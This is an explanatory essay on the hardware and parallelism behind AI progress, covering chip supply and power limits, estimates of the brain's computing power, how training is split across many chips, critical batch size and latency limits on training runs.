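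The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the computing power needed for training. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023. If training compute grows 5-fold a year and the length of training runs grows 1.53-fold, each run needs about 3.3 times as much computing power as one a year earlier. The share of the world's supply used by a single run would then have to rise by about 30% a year. There is some room for this because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. But the same chips also have to serve customers, and Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

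Memory is one cause of scarcity. High-bandwidth memory is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and *What you need to know about AI chips* describes it as perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025. Three companies make most of it.

Electricity is another limit, because a parallel computer needs power for every chip. An AI chip uses about 1,000 watts at full load, and by late 2025 the world's AI data centres had a power capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Chips are becoming more efficient by a factor of about 1.3 a year: NVIDIA's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020. But with the computing power of new chips growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, their demand for electricity would still almost double annually.

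For now, companies keep building larger data centres. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has the computing power of an estimated 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so much of the capacity for 2028 is already under construction or in planning.

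### The forecast that AI would stall

If AI depended mainly on Moore's law, its progress should have slowed as the law weakened. MIT Technology Review's *How AI Can Keep Accelerating After Moore's Law* (2017) reported that neither Moore's law nor Dennard scaling still held, at a time when researchers at Google were using hundreds of GPUs for two weeks on one experiment. But it predicted that AI would keep advancing, because engineers could tailor chips to the arithmetic of machine learning. Doug Burger, an engineer at Microsoft, told the magazine that AI could have "decades of scaling left".

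Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* (2023) describes a much more pessimistic scenario, in which memory bandwidth limits training. A large training run at the time took about six months, and Constantin estimated that 2.5 of those months were spent moving data to and from memory. Memory bandwidth had grown only 30-fold in 20 years. If it kept growing at that rate, and developers did not let the time spent on memory more than double, training compute could grow at most 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. In that scenario, Constantin wrote, GPT-5 would arrive in 2040.

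OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. The name is weak evidence because OpenAI chooses it, but the figures for computing power support the same conclusion. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it passes the limit for 2030 in about eight months. The largest data centre known to Epoch AI grew more than ninefold between August 2024 and May 2026.

The scenario failed for reasons that matter for parallel hardware in general. Each added GPU brings its own memory, so a thousand GPUs have a thousand times the memory bandwidth of one, and the links between them become the bottleneck. With stacked memory, bandwidth in NVIDIA's best GPUs has grown by almost 30% a year, compared with the older trend of about 19% in Constantin's figures. Programmers also found ways to fetch data less often. Constantin had named faster memory and better algorithms as possible solutions, and the 2040 date assumed that memory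 would remain the limit. In a milder scenario in the same article, chip performance grew until 2040.

How badly the broader forecast has done depends on what counts as the end of Moore's law. If the law ended when transistors stopped getting cheaper, which Constantin's own data puts in 2011, the forecast has had fifteen years to come true. Yet Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train AI models has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, more than a billionfold in all. If the law is about transistor density, it has only slowed down, and nobody has yet seen what happens to AI when transistors stop shrinking altogether.

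A better argument for a coming slowdown is that many of the recent gains can happen only once. Numbers have already shrunk from 32 bits to 4. Going to 1 bit, if neural networks could work at that precision, would allow only two more halvings. A company can move from ordinary arithmetic units to matrix units once, and it can take space from 64-bit arithmetic only until none is left. Adding a second die doubles the silicon, but adding a third increases it by only half. For these reasons, Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that GPUs will keep improving at the rates they measured.

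A comparison NVIDIA often uses shows how much these steps contributed. In 2024 Jensen Huang presented a thousandfold gain in AI performance over eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 to 20,000 trillion on the B200. The P100 figure is for 16-bit numbers and the B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers, which accounts for a factor of about 4. Another factor of 2 comes from a feature that skips zeros and works only if half of the numbers in each small group are zero. The B200's second die contributes a further factor of 2. The remaining factor of about 66 includes the gain from introducing matrix units.

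The argument is convincing for single chips. With new manufacturing processes adding only 15% to 20% to density, the best GPUs are unlikely to keep doubling their 16-bit performance every 1.3 years once these other sources run out. The argument is weaker for AI as a whole, because better chips supplied only about a quarter of the growth in training compute. If chips stopped improving and runs stopped getting longer, the increase in the number of chips would still multiply training compute by 1.69 each year, which is faster than a doubling every two years. Each doubling would need twice as many chips and twice as much electricity, and sustaining the 1.69-fold rate for ten years would take about 190 times as many chips.

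Better software would reduce that cost. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the 8-bit computing power of the chips grew 2.6-fold. The end of Moore's law would therefore make further growth much more expensive, but would not stop it immediately. How soon it became too expensive would depend on how much companies could earn from the systems they trained.

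## Does the brain show that slow, parallel hardware is enough for general intelligence?

The brain shows that slow, parallel hardware can support general intelligence. Its neurons, or nerve cells, fire at most a few hundred times a second, but working in parallel they produce the human abilities that are the standard for general AI. The brain is much weaker evidence that engineers can find software that does the same on chips.

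### The hundred-step rule

In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard compared the speed of neurons with the speed of thought. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987), in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, set out the argument. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs. At 5 milliseconds per response, the longest possible chain of neurons, each waiting for the one before, is

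0.5 seconds / 0.005 seconds = 100 steps

The AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for such tasks and were far less general. The brain needs only a hundred, so it must do an enormous amount of work in each step. A 4 GHz processor runs 2 billion cycles in the same half second, which is 20 million times the brain's number of steps.

Feldman and colleagues use the sentence "Bob threw a ball" to show how a wide, shallow computation could work. Their network has a unit for each meaning of each word. Compatible meanings strengthen each other and rival meanings weaken each other, all at the same time. If "for charity" follows, it activates the "dance" meaning of "ball". That weakens the "sphere" meaning, which weakens the "propel" meaning of "threw". The network settles on the new reading without searching the combinations one by one.

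Parallelism also has limits. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye, so a separate neuron for every possible line between two points would take about a trillion neurons (a million squared), ten times as many as the roughly 100 billion in the whole brain.

The figure of a hundred depends on what counts as a step. Mallon, in lecture notes on the argument, points out that printing a document is one step for the person who clicks the button and many for the computer. If each neuron does work that would take a chip ten sequential steps, the limit rises to 1,000, still 2 million times fewer than the processor's cycles. Feedback may also send signals through the same neurons more than once. Treves, Rolls and Simmen (1997) cite evidence that a neuron can give most of its information about an image within a few tens of milliseconds during face recognition. Their analysis of a model memory network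 suggested that feedback could still be fast enough to operate in that time.

Fodor and Pylyshyn raised a more fundamental objection in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They held that thinking works by applying rules to symbols, as conventional programs do. They replied that the hundred-step rule excludes only the "absurd" idea that brains run such programs the way electronic computers do. Symbol processing can also be parallel. This reply defends their theory of the mind well, but in making it they concede the point about hardware. They also doubted that the firing of neurons is always the relevant event, since chemical processes inside neurons run on many time scales. If some of the faster ones are important, a hundred steps is too low an estimate.

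### Estimates of the brain's computing power

The robotics researcher Hans Moravec started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (Moravec, 1998), he treats it as a device that makes a million detections of edges or motion, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

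1 million × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second. The estimate depends heavily on what Moravec scales by. He recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had earlier used the number of neurons instead of size and got 10 trillion.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares four ways to estimate the answer and is based partly on consultations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote the report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The method he trusts most counts signals between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other, and an average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so signals cross synapses 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ times a second.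 If each crossing takes 1 to 100 FLOPs to reproduce, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The table compares the estimates with NVIDIA's B300, which has a peak rate of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers.

| Method | Operations per second | Number of B300s |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's retina comparison | 10¹⁴ | 0.04 |
| Signals between neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 0.004 to 44 |
| Neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ | 4 to 44,000 |
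| Neural networks that classify images | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | 0.004 to 130 |
| Communication between neurons | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | 4 to 130 |
| Physical limit on the brain's energy budget | at most 7 × 10²¹ | 3 million |

The image-classification row shows how uncertain these estimates are. A network called EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10⁹ FLOPs per image, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten images a second, roughly the rate at which people recognise pictures. To scale this up to a whole brain, Carlsmith had to guess how much of the visual system does comparable work and how much more computation human-level accuracy would take. He calls these guesses "very made-up". The last row assumes an ideal computer that runs on the brain's 20 watts and uses only the minimum energy that physics requires for erasing information. This limits what a computer could do with that energy, but a brain need not work by performing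 FLOPs.

Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to match the human brain's abilities, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed below 10%. These are estimates of how much would be enough, and a better design might need much less. He warns that the experts he spoke to may lean towards low figures.

By his best guess, a single B300 has more than twice the arithmetic speed needed, though it uses about 55 times the brain's power. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 now provides even 10²¹ FLOP/s in one place, with the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each.

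A single 4 GHz processor core that handled one synapse crossing per cycle would need between 21 minutes and 35 hours to work through half a second of brain activity, which shows why the brain's parallelism matters.

### Memory and communication

A brain-sized computation needs memory as well as arithmetic. Moravec assumed that each of 100 trillion synapses stores about one byte, for a total of 100 terabytes. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so holding that much takes about 350 of them. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a brain simulation whose synapse strengths would have filled 10,000 terabytes. According to Carlsmith, he lacked the memory to store them and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

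Fetching data from memory is a further problem. A B300 can do about 290 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. If a program fetches a one-byte synapse strength and does only 1 to 100 operations with it, the arithmetic units sit idle for at least two-thirds of the time. Fetching one byte for each of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ crossings a second would need the memory bandwidth of between 1 and about 130 B300s. The 350 GPUs needed for storage would have enough bandwidth between them, but would then have to exchange signals with one another.

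Brains largely avoid moving stored data around because memory and processing share the same circuits in the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer (Sejnowski, 1987). Each neuron also connects to thousands of others. Feldman and colleagues wrote that on the chips of the 1980s, a connection from one circuit to six others was already unusual. Chips can partly make up for having fewer connections with speed. Because electronic switches are about a million times as fast as neurons, and each neuron sends only a few bits at a time, one wire can carry the signals of many connections in turn.

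It is uncertain how far speed makes up for missing connections. Carlsmith reports a loose estimate by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that the brain's capacity for communication is no greater than that of NVIDIA's V100, a GPU from 2017. By this comparison, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less might be enough. The research group AI Impacts used a test in which computers follow links through a random network, and got the 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in the table, which is at least 100 times higher. A few hundred GPUs is a more realistic minimum than one for a machine that stores as much as a brain, though software that works differently might need less memory.

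### Long trains of thought

Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, applied the hundred-step rule only to simple tasks, and Chater and Oaksford likewise describe it as a limit on processes that last less than a second. The rule therefore covers quick tasks such as recognising a face, but it gives no reason to think that deliberation, such as proving a theorem, which can take months, also needs few sequential steps.

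Neurons do not speed up during long thoughts, however, so the same arithmetic limits how deep those can be.

| Human activity | Neural steps in order, at 5 milliseconds each | Time for as many cycles at 4 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a picture (half a second) | 100 | 25 nanoseconds |
| An hour of thought | 720,000 | 0.18 milliseconds |
| A 40-year career, at 2,000 hours a year | 58 billion | 14 seconds |

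Human-level deliberation does not need a faster clock than chips already have. A machine that took 5 milliseconds, or 20 million cycles, to do what the whole brain does in that time would keep pace with a person. A chip needs far more than one cycle for that work, so it is unrealistic to expect a career's worth of thought in 14 seconds.

The objection does weaken the claim that adding more components will make a long train of thought finish sooner. If an hour of thought really consists of 720,000 steps that each depend on the one before, a second brain can't halve the time. The brain is evidence only that slow components are enough when many of them work together.

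### Evolution as the training run

Another objection is that an extremely serial process produced the adult brain, even if thinking itself is parallel. The brain evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and each generation had to live before the next could inherit anything.

If engineers had to repeat this evolutionary process, a rough estimate suggests it would take them decades. Vertebrates have existed for about 500 million years, which is about 3 × 10¹⁸ sequential neural steps at 5 milliseconds each. A computer that simulated all living animals in parallel, and needed only one 4 GHz cycle per step, would still take 25 years, and more chips would not shorten this because the steps must run in order.

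The usual reply is that a brain also learns within one lifetime, using the same parallel tissue it thinks with. Evolution can't have specified most of what an adult knows. Moravec estimates the human genome at only a few billion bits and synaptic memory at 100 terabytes, or 800 trillion bits. He argues that the brain starts out with largely regular structures, which learning then shapes.

This comparison shows that the genome cannot list the synapses individually, but not how hard the genome was to find. A short program can take a great deal of computation to discover, just as someone who doesn't know a lock's code of a few digits may have to try thousands of combinations. The genome's few billion bits might contain a learning method that only a very long search could produce.

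But engineers, unlike evolution, can test designs without waiting for animals to grow up, borrow ideas from existing brains and copy a successful system immediately. Moravec points out that robots, unlike animals, can receive everything another machine has learned. The objection from evolution therefore gives little reason to think that general AI needs a long serial search, but it does give strong reason to doubt that the brain shows how much computation developing general AI will take.

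### Serial and parallel machines imitating each other

Simulating the brain cell by cell would involve another serial process. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, a discussion on Physics Forums, quotes a 1985 Byte magazine article by John Stevens. He wrote that simulating 10 milliseconds of one retinal nerve cell meant solving about 500 simultaneous equations 100 times, which would take a Cray supercomputer at least several minutes. Each solution covers a tenth of a millisecond and depends on the one before, so simulating a second of activity takes 10,000 steps in order.

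The number of steps is manageable, since a 2 GHz chip keeping pace with a real brain would have 200,000 cycles for each step. The amount of work per step is a bigger problem. If all 100 billion neurons needed 500 equations, and each equation took ten operations per step, the total would be 5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, which would take more than 2,000 B300s running at their peak rate. Carlsmith expects that most of this detail is unnecessary, because a process inside a cell affects what the brain can do only if it changes the signals the cell sends to others. In any case, AI developers don't have to copy neurons.

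A serial machine can generally imitate a parallel one by calculating the first step for every unit in turn, storing the results, and then moving on to the second step. This takes longer in proportion to the number of units, but it never gets stuck. Extra processors, however, may not speed up serial work such as repeated squaring at all, because each step depends on the previous one. Computers that are more serial than a brain therefore have an advantage in this respect. They can run the brain's kind of program, and their much faster clocks also let them run programs that need too many sequential steps for neurons.

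This reply removes one worry about Amdahl's law, that intelligence itself might demand a faster clock. But while the brain shows that at least one highly parallel route to general intelligence exists, developers might find a more serial one first. Some forms of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, have to wait for the result of one action before choosing the next. Slower progress in chips still matters to someone who doubts that easily parallelised methods will lead to general AI, because more money would then mostly buy more processors, which more serial methods can't fully use.

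### From possibility to a working machine

People can have enough hardware to simulate a nervous system and still not know what to run on it. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Any modern computer is fast enough to run a simple model of 302 neurons. Yet Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

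Better measurements alone might not solve this. In a 2017 study that Carlsmith describes, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor. They could observe and change every part of it, and engineers already knew how it worked. The methods found patterns in the data but did not reveal how the chip processed information.

Forecasts based on hardware alone have had the same problem. Hardware that might have been sufficient in principle arrived well before the software. In the 1980s Moravec expected a $10,000 computer to reach 10 trillion operations a second by about 2020 or 2030. In 2020 a V100 GPU cost about $10,000 and could do up to 100 trillion, enough to meet even his higher estimate from 1998. GPT-4, released three years later, fell far short of general AI on the scale proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues.

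Training adds to the computation required. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOPs to label a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. A person's upbringing is a kind of training run too. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, twenty years of brain activity comes to about 6 × 10²³ FLOPs. A thousand B300s working at their peak rate could do that much arithmetic in three days, but only if the learning can be divided among them. Human learning doesn't show whether it can, because every child learns one day after another.

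## Why can neural network training be spread over so many chips?

Thousands of chips can share the training of one neural network because nearly all the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, whose parts can be computed independently. Some of the work still has to happen in order. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, and within a step the data passes through the network's layers in sequence. This serial part has taken very little of the time in recent training runs, but it grows as models get larger.

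### One multiplication in two steps

Each entry in the product of two matrices (grids of numbers) combines one row of the first with one column of the second. Suppose the first matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the second has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).

| Entry of the product | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 | 19 |
| Top right | 1 × 6 + 2 × 8 | 22 |
| Bottom left | 3 × 5 + 4 × 7 | 43 |
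| Bottom right | 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 | 50 |

That is eight multiplications and four additions, so a single arithmetic unit needs 12 steps. Eight units need only two steps, because they can do all the multiplications in the first and all the additions in the second.

Multiplying two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices takes about 1.1 billion multiplications, which could all happen at once with enough units. Each entry in the result is a sum of 1,024 products, which the units can add in pairs in ten rounds. Going from 2 by 2 matrices to this size therefore raises the number of multiplications from 8 to more than a billion, but lengthens the longest chain of dependent steps only from 2 to 11.

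A layer of a neural network multiplies a matrix of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, by a matrix of data. In a language model, each column of the data stands for one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimates that in training Falcon-180B, a 2023 language model with 180 billion weights, a typical multiplication on a single GPU had dimensions of 12,288, 6,144 and 2,048. That is 155 billion multiply-adds, which an NVIDIA A100 can do in about a millisecond. A unit that did one multiply-add per cycle at 4 GHz would need 39 seconds.

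### Four ways to split a training run

A developer trains a language model by having it predict each next token in a large body of text and measuring its error, called the loss. The computer then calculates the gradient, which shows how much the loss would change if any given weight increased slightly. It moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with new text. The text used for one update is called a batch and often contains several million tokens.

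The simplest way to share this work is data parallelism. Every chip, or group of chips, keeps a full copy of the model and handles part of the batch, and the chips then average their gradients. A model with a single weight w shows why this gives the right answer. Say the model predicts w × x, the correct answer is y, and the loss is (w × x − y)². The gradient for one example is then 2x(w × x − y). With w = 1 and a batch of four examples on two chips:

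| Chip | x | y | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | −4 |
| A | 2 | 5 | −12 |
| B | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| B | 3 | 6 | −18 |

Chip A's average gradient is −8 and chip B's is −10, so the average of the two is −9. One chip with all four examples would get −36 / 4, which is also −9. If the update subtracts a tenth of the gradient, w rises to 1.9 on both chips, as it would on one. If the chips had unequal shares of the batch, they would have to weight each average by its number of examples.

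The chips have to exchange a gradient for every weight, once per update. With N copies of the model, each copy receives 2(N − 1)/N numbers per weight. That is 1 number with two copies and 1.998 with a thousand, so the traffic per copy less than doubles. But the arithmetic per copy shrinks as copies are added, because each one gets a smaller part of the batch, so eventually the chips spend more time exchanging gradients than calculating them.

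Tensor parallelism splits the multiplication inside a layer. In the 2-by-2 example, one chip could work out 1 × 5 while another worked out 2 × 7, and they would then add their results. This lets a group of chips share a layer too large for any one of them, but they have to combine results for every token at every layer, in both the forward and backward passes. Tensor parallelism requires so much communication that it works best between GPUs with very fast links, such as the eight in a typical server.

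Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a different set of layers. A chip only has to pass on its output for each token, which in Falcon-180B is a list of 12,288 numbers. The difficulty is idle time. If a whole batch went through four chips at once, three of them would always be waiting. Engineers therefore cut the batch into m pieces that follow each other through the S stages, and the share of time each chip sits idle becomes

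idle share = (S − 1) / (S − 1 + m)

With 4 stages and 12 pieces, the chips are idle for 3/15, or 20%, of the time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe a newer schedule that eliminates this idle time. On the way back through the layers, earlier stages need only one part of a chip's gradient calculation, so the chip can do that part first and save the rest for when it would otherwise be idle. With four stages, this requires at least seven pieces and about twice the memory.

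Expert parallelism works only for models in which each layer has several alternative sets of weights, called experts. A small part of the model, the router, picks one or a few experts for each token. Different chips hold different experts, and each token goes to the chip or chips that hold the experts picked for it. If the router sends too many tokens to the same expert, the other chips have to wait for the chip that holds it.

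| Method | What a chip holds | What it exchanges | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Full model, part of the batch | Gradients for all weights | Once per update |
| Tensor | Part of every layer | Partial results for every token | Several times per layer |
| Pipeline | A few whole layers | Output for every token | At each change of chip |
| Expert | Some of the experts | Tokens and their results | At each layer with experts |

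According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, the matrix multiplications that make up most of the work of training can be divided among chips in only four ways. A single multiplication can be split by data or by weights. Whole multiplications can also be assigned to different chips, either by layer or by expert.

Large training runs combine these methods because splitting the work along several dimensions reduces communication between chips. Suppose 64 chips share a matrix multiplication whose three dimensions are equal. Cutting it into 64 slabs along one dimension requires seven times as much communication as cutting it into 64 cubes, four along each dimension. Under simplified assumptions, the most efficient way to use 16 times as many GPUs is to double the number of model copies, double the number of pipeline stages and split each layer into four times as many parts.

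### From two graphics cards to the transformer

Neural network researchers adopted GPUs to do this kind of arithmetic. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford used one to train a network with 100 million weights in about a day, a job that took weeks on an ordinary processor. Three years later Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, a program that labels photographs, on two gaming cards in less than a week. The network was too big for the memory of one card, so they put half of most layers on each and let the cards exchange results only at certain layers. In the main image-recognition contest of 2012, AlexNet's error rate was 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) treats AlexNet as the tipping point at which deep learning began to advance with improvements in GPUs.

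Language was harder to parallelise. The leading language systems of the time were recurrent networks, which process a text one token at a time and keep a running summary. The summary after the tenth token depends on the summary after the ninth, so a text of 4,096 tokens takes at least 4,096 sequential steps. More chips can process other texts at the same time but can't finish any one text sooner.

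In 2017 a group at Google introduced the transformer, which has no running summary. Each position in the text looks directly at the positions before it, in an operation known as attention, and the network can calculate this for all positions at once. During training the whole text is already there, so the model can predict the second token from the first and the thousandth from the 999 before it in the same pass. For a text of 4,096 tokens and a network of 100 layers, the longest chain of dependent layer calculations has 100 links in a transformer and 4,195 in a recurrent network, even if the recurrent network's layers overlap as much as possible. (The advantage disappears when a model writes new text, because the next token does not exist yet.)

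Attention requires extra arithmetic because it compares pairs of positions, and 4,096 tokens form about 8.4 million pairs. This work grows with the square of the text's length, while a recurrent network's work grows only in proportion to the length. The extra arithmetic is usually worthwhile on parallel hardware, since for most of a training run attention still takes little computation compared with the multiplications by weights. Google's largest translation model trained in three and a half days on eight GPUs and beat earlier systems. Transformers soon replaced recurrent networks in nearly all large language models.

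### What still has to happen in order

Three things put a floor under the length of a training run: updates follow one another, layers follow one another, and every multiplication and message takes some minimum time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combine them in one formula. In their simplified model each layer has two matrix multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back that have to wait for each other, so

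shortest possible run = 4 × layers × minimum time per multiplication × (training tokens / batch size)

They put the minimum time at 9 microseconds. Half of this is the shortest time they measured for a matrix multiplication on an A100, however small the matrices, and the rest allows for a message between chips. With 100 layers, an update takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. A model that trains on 15 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million needs 3.75 million updates, so no number of chips could finish the run in less than 3 hours and 45 minutes.

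A three-month run is nearly 600 times as long as this. In the large runs of 2024, a matrix multiplication took 1 to 10 milliseconds on each GPU, so a few microseconds of unavoidable delay hardly mattered.

Limited bandwidth is a milder problem than latency. When the links between chips can't carry enough data, adding GPUs also adds links, so the cluster still gets faster. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that the share of time a GPU does useful work is then inversely proportional to the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs. With the fourth root, 16 times as many GPUs would each work half as efficiently and together deliver eight times the throughput. Once latency is the limit, adding GPUs no longer increases throughput, as in Amdahl's law.

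### How large a batch is useful

Developers can reduce the number of updates needed to get through the same data by making the batch bigger. Each update then uses more text, so more chips can work on it. Doubling the batch roughly halves the number of updates the model needs while the batch is below a threshold called the critical batch size, but far above that threshold, a bigger batch saves almost no updates.

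The reason is statistical. A gradient from a few examples is a noisy estimate of the gradient for all possible text, and averaging over more examples reduces the noise. Once the estimate is good enough to show the right direction, further precision is wasted. McCandlish and colleagues proposed a formula for this point in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), which Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, give in its simplest form:

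critical batch size ≈ tr(Σ) / |G|²

G is the true gradient, |G|² is the sum of its squared entries, and tr(Σ) is the variance of the gradient from one example to the next, summed over all weights. In the two-chip example the four gradients were −4, −12, −2 and −18. Their average is −9 and their variance is 41, so the formula gives 41/81, or about half an example. All four point the same way, and any one of them would have been a good enough guide. Later in training, the gradients vary more relative to their average. If they were −4, 6, −2 and 2, the average would be 0.5, the variance 14.75 and the critical batch size 59 examples.

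The same theory predicts how much progress an update makes at other batch sizes. The table gives the number of updates and the amount of data needed to reach a given loss, each as a multiple of its minimum.

| Batch size | Updates | Data |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the critical size | 11 | 1.1 |
| The critical size | 2 | 2 |
| Ten times the critical size | 1.1 | 11 |

Going from the first row to the second makes training more than five times as fast with less than twice the computation. The third row takes more than five times the computation of the second and reduces the number of updates by less than half.

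Merrill and colleagues doubt that the formula works for real language models, because it assumes a simpler way of updating the weights than developers use and a loss that curves equally in all directions. They measured the critical size directly on OLMo, a family of models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They restarted training from various points in the original run with different batch sizes, continued for 2 billion tokens each time, and looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably worsen the loss. The critical size was close to zero at the start, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. The formula gave values several orders of magnitude too low. The result was similar for models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights.

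The researchers also applied this finding by starting a run with a small batch and doubling it twice as the critical batch size rose. The run needed 43% fewer updates than the original and ended with a slightly lower loss.

Other measurements roughly agree. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a rule that Zhang and colleagues fitted in 2024:

critical batch size in tokens = 22.91 × (training tokens)^0.47

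For the 600 billion tokens planned for OLMo, the rule gives a batch size of 8 million tokens. That is about half the figure Merrill and colleagues found, but the rule describes a whole run, including the early part when only small batches work. For 10.4 billion tokens, the rule gives 1.2 million, while *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) found almost no loss of quality at 2 million.

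The critical batch size also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that AdamW, long the standard choice, became unstable and gained less and less as batches grew, while Muon, a newer optimizer, still worked well at much larger sizes. Some of the apparent need to train in sequential steps therefore comes from current methods, and better mathematics can reduce it.

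Amdahl and Gustafson disagreed about whether the serial part of a job grows with the job. These rules roughly suggest that in training it does, unlike in Sandia's simulations, but much more slowly. Suppose a developer uses 100 times as much data and 100 times as many weights, which takes 10,000 times as much computation. By Zhang's rule, the batch can grow 8.7-fold, so the number of updates grows 11.5-fold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate from published models that the number of layers grows with the 0.27th power of the number of weights, or 3.5-fold here. The serial part, which is the chain of dependent steps, therefore becomes about 40 times as long, or about 75 times with the slower growth in batch size that they assume. In both cases it grows less than a hundredth as much as the total computation.

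### The largest run that fits in three months

The chain does grow, which limits the size of the model a developer can train in a fixed time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated GPU clusters and searched for the best way to divide training runs of increasing size among the GPUs. With H100s and a limit of three months, efficiency began to fall substantially at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOPs, mainly because of the time spent moving data. Above about 2 × 10³¹ FLOPs, latency made it impossible to finish a run in that time, even inefficiently.

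The first of these limits is close. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, could do about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOPs in three months at its theoretical peak. The second is much further away, and developers would probably run out of money before reaching it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that a run of 10³⁰ FLOPs would cost more than a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices. A run at the latency limit would cost about twenty times that.

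Neither limit is precise. In the simplified version of the model, both grow with the square of the batch size and the square of the training time, and shrink with the square of the number of layers, so a modest error in any of these causes a large error in the limits. The estimate uses batches of about 4 million tokens. Replacing this with the 17 million that Merrill and colleagues later measured would raise the limits about 18-fold, and running for nine months would raise them another ninefold. With the special networks already on sale in 2024, which have faster links between servers, efficiency would not fall until about 10³⁰ FLOPs. However, the simulation assumes that no GPU ever breaks down, which is far from true in a cluster of a million, and accounting for failures would lower the limits.

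Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect better hardware to add at most a factor of about a hundred. Larger gains would have to come from replacing serial work with parallel work, using bigger batches or models with fewer, wider layers. If the critical batch size grows as fast as the Chinese developer DeepSeek has reported, efficient runs could reach 3 × 10³³ FLOPs, though they consider this rather optimistic. They also complain that researchers have paid little attention to the question, given its importance.

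### Learning from long attempts

Training a model to predict the next token suits parallel hardware because the right answers are already in the text. Developers now follow this first phase with reinforcement learning, but there the model must finish attempting a task, such as fixing a fault in a program, before a test or a judge can score the result. The update then makes successful behaviour more likely.

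Many attempts can run at the same time, so more chips still help, and McCandlish and colleagues cite four projects from 2018 that used large batches in reinforcement learning. But more chips provide more attempts per update without shortening any of them. If an attempt takes ten minutes, a developer who waits for it to finish before each update can make at most 144 updates a day, or about 13,000 in ninety days. If it takes ten hours, the limit is 216 updates in ninety days, compared with 3.75 million in the 15-trillion-token run above.

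Chips spend more time waiting when attempts vary in length. Suppose 999 attempts take ten minutes each and one takes two hours. If every chip waits for the last attempt, the chips are busy 8% of the time on average. Developers can avoid this by updating the model with whatever has finished while the longer attempts continue. Those attempts then come from an older version of the model, and if that version is too old, they are a poor guide to how the current version should change.

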